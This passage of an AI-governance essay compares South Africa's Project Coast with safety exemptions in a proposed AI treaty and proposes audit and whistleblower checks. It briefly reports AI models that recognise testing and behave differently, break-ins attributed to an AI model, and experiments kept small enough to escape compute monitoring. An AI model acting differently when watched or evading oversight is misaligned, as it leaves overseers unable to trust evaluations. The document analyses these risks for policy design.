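This seriously weakens the comparison, but inside South Africa the defensive mandate still worked much like an exemption, because it helped persuade the minister and the scientists. A safety exemption could reassure a company's own staff in the same way. The EU's exclusions also resemble Project Coast more closely, because a developer can rely on them without telling anyone.

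#### The BWC had no inspectors

Project Coast operated without inspection, so it cannot show that an exemption fails when inspectors are present. A critic could fairly argue that the lack of inspection caused the harm and that the permission for defensive work was incidental. Protechnik's protective work in South Africa later came under regular international inspection, which gives this view some support.

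*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which both have inspectors, as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. If an AI agreement copied them, Project Coast would be a less useful guide. But inspectors would still need a standard to apply, because at Larkfield they could measure the excess computing exactly and still have to decide whether the extra training counted as evaluation.

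#### A company is not a state at war

The SADF could classify documents and offer a manufacturer immunity from prosecution, and directors at RRL believed that anyone who talked might be killed. AI researchers in most countries face nothing like this, and they have rare skills. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people could help advance the most capable models. An unhappy researcher can find another job more easily than Schalk van Rensburg could.

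Companies have also made admissions that have no parallel in South Africa's declarations. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several from Anthropic's August report, including one that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and another about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

But a company can be open about an incident without explaining it fairly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a critic's complaint about a letter to the US Congress in which Anthropic attributed Claude's break-ins to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

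Delta G and RRL were also companies, at least on paper. The nearest AI equivalent would be a private developer with a secret government customer. It would have commercial motives and some of a state's power to keep people quiet, and the EU's defence exclusion might cover the systems it built.

#### Large computing sites are easier to see

RRL did its most incriminating work in a few laboratories, and a bottle of cholera bacteria is small enough to carry in a pocket, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these chips, like nuclear material, can be counted and come from few suppliers. It also cites the chemical weapons treaty's controls on precursors, the ingredients for making a weapon, as a model for chip controls, but warns that all such analogies have significant limits.

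This is a good reason to expect fewer fully hidden AI projects. It helps less with exemptions, where the site is already known but its purpose is in doubt. RRL's neighbours, for example, could see its buildings without knowing what they were for.

Some important AI research also needs little computing power. Many of the experiments that Scher considers too small to detect need only about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of what the draft treaty allows in a training run without approval. A laboratory with a large approved project could run such experiments alongside it and barely increase its electricity use.

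#### Software is easier to copy

AI is the harder case in this respect because software can be copied. Officials could have weighed Delta G's stock of CR and watched it burn. RRL's bacteria were more like software, since anyone with a small sample could grow more.

A trained model is even easier to copy. When Larkfield's exception expires, it can delete the model in front of an inspector, but it cannot prove that nobody kept another copy. The model could also be stolen, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. The main reassurance is that a very large model still needs many chips to run, although smaller ones can run on consumer hardware.

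AI models are also harder to test reliably than Project Coast's materials, such as anthrax, because they increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists this among its limitations and notes that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. An inspector who tested Larkfield's model could therefore underestimate it.

#### One case gives no rate

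People study Project Coast because it went wrong. Defensive programmes that only made vaccines and masks attract much less attention, so the famous cases are a biased sample. Nobody knows how many governments have run defensive programmes or how many abuses remain undiscovered. If 40 governments had run them and only South Africa's had done offensive work, the rate of abuse would be 2.5 per cent. If only ten had, and three more abuses were still undiscovered, it would be 40 per cent.

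Project Coast shows how people used a defensive mandate to do offensive weapons work, but legislators cannot estimate from it how likely the next laboratory is to do the same. That likelihood matters when deciding how much to spend on checks, because most of the cost would fall on researchers who had done nothing wrong.

### Checks that would have caught Project Coast

Several fairly ordinary checks would probably have exposed the offensive work, and each has a cost for honest laboratories.

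| Check | What it would probably have found | Cost to honest research |
|---|---|---|
| An independent toxicologist reads the research reports | Interest in untraceable poisons by August 1985 | Qualified people are scarce, and each one could leak secrets |
| Someone outside the laboratory keeps a log of what leaves it | Poisoned food and drink going to the police in 1989 | Sharing samples or models takes longer |
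| Auditors compare protective results with spending | Few treatments, and hardly any suits for troops by 1987 | Slow or unsuccessful research looks suspicious |
| An office outside the chain of command hears complaints | Directors' doubts in the 1980s, and Jan Lourens's weapons by 1993 | Mistaken or malicious complaints take time to investigate |
| Outside inspectors visit at short notice | Bacteria and poisons with no matching protective project | Visits interrupt work and may expose trade secrets |

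The toxicologist would have achieved the most for the least effort. One person reading RRL's reports for a few weeks could have asked why so much of the research concerned killing without leaving traces. For AI, the equivalent would be a specialist with no stake in the company who could read an exempt project's code and experiment logs. METR's staff come close to this at Anthropic, but they are assessing risk, and someone would have to ask them to check whether a project's purpose had changed as well.

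Comparing results with spending would need the most care. RRL's microbiologists wrote "has military application" on their proposals because managers rewarded it. If AI researchers had to prove a safety benefit every year, they would soon write "safety" on everything, and an auditor would learn little from their claims.

The complaints office might have worked earlier than the table suggests. Van Rensburg soon understood that RRL's work was offensive, but he was afraid and had nowhere safe to report it. When Lourens complained, he was sent to the general who wanted the weapons back. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests how to avoid this in a government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to resolve those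 concerns, not just record them. A board of technical experts could block decisions, and the people who measured risk would be separate from those who managed it.

Scher considers a cheaper option, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. He expects this to fail against a highly competent violator. It would have been much less effective at RRL, where the need-to-know rule would have let many junior staff sign in good faith.

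Verification could place a larger burden on AI research than it would have on a few South African laboratories. Baker and colleagues warn that it can expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would spare most university researchers but miss small experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for biological AI tools, whose harmful uses are hard to restrict without hampering legitimate research.

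These checks would have achieved little if the results had gone only to the officers protecting Basson. Whoever checks a safety exemption would need the authority to continue over the project leader's objections, and someone outside the organisation to report to.
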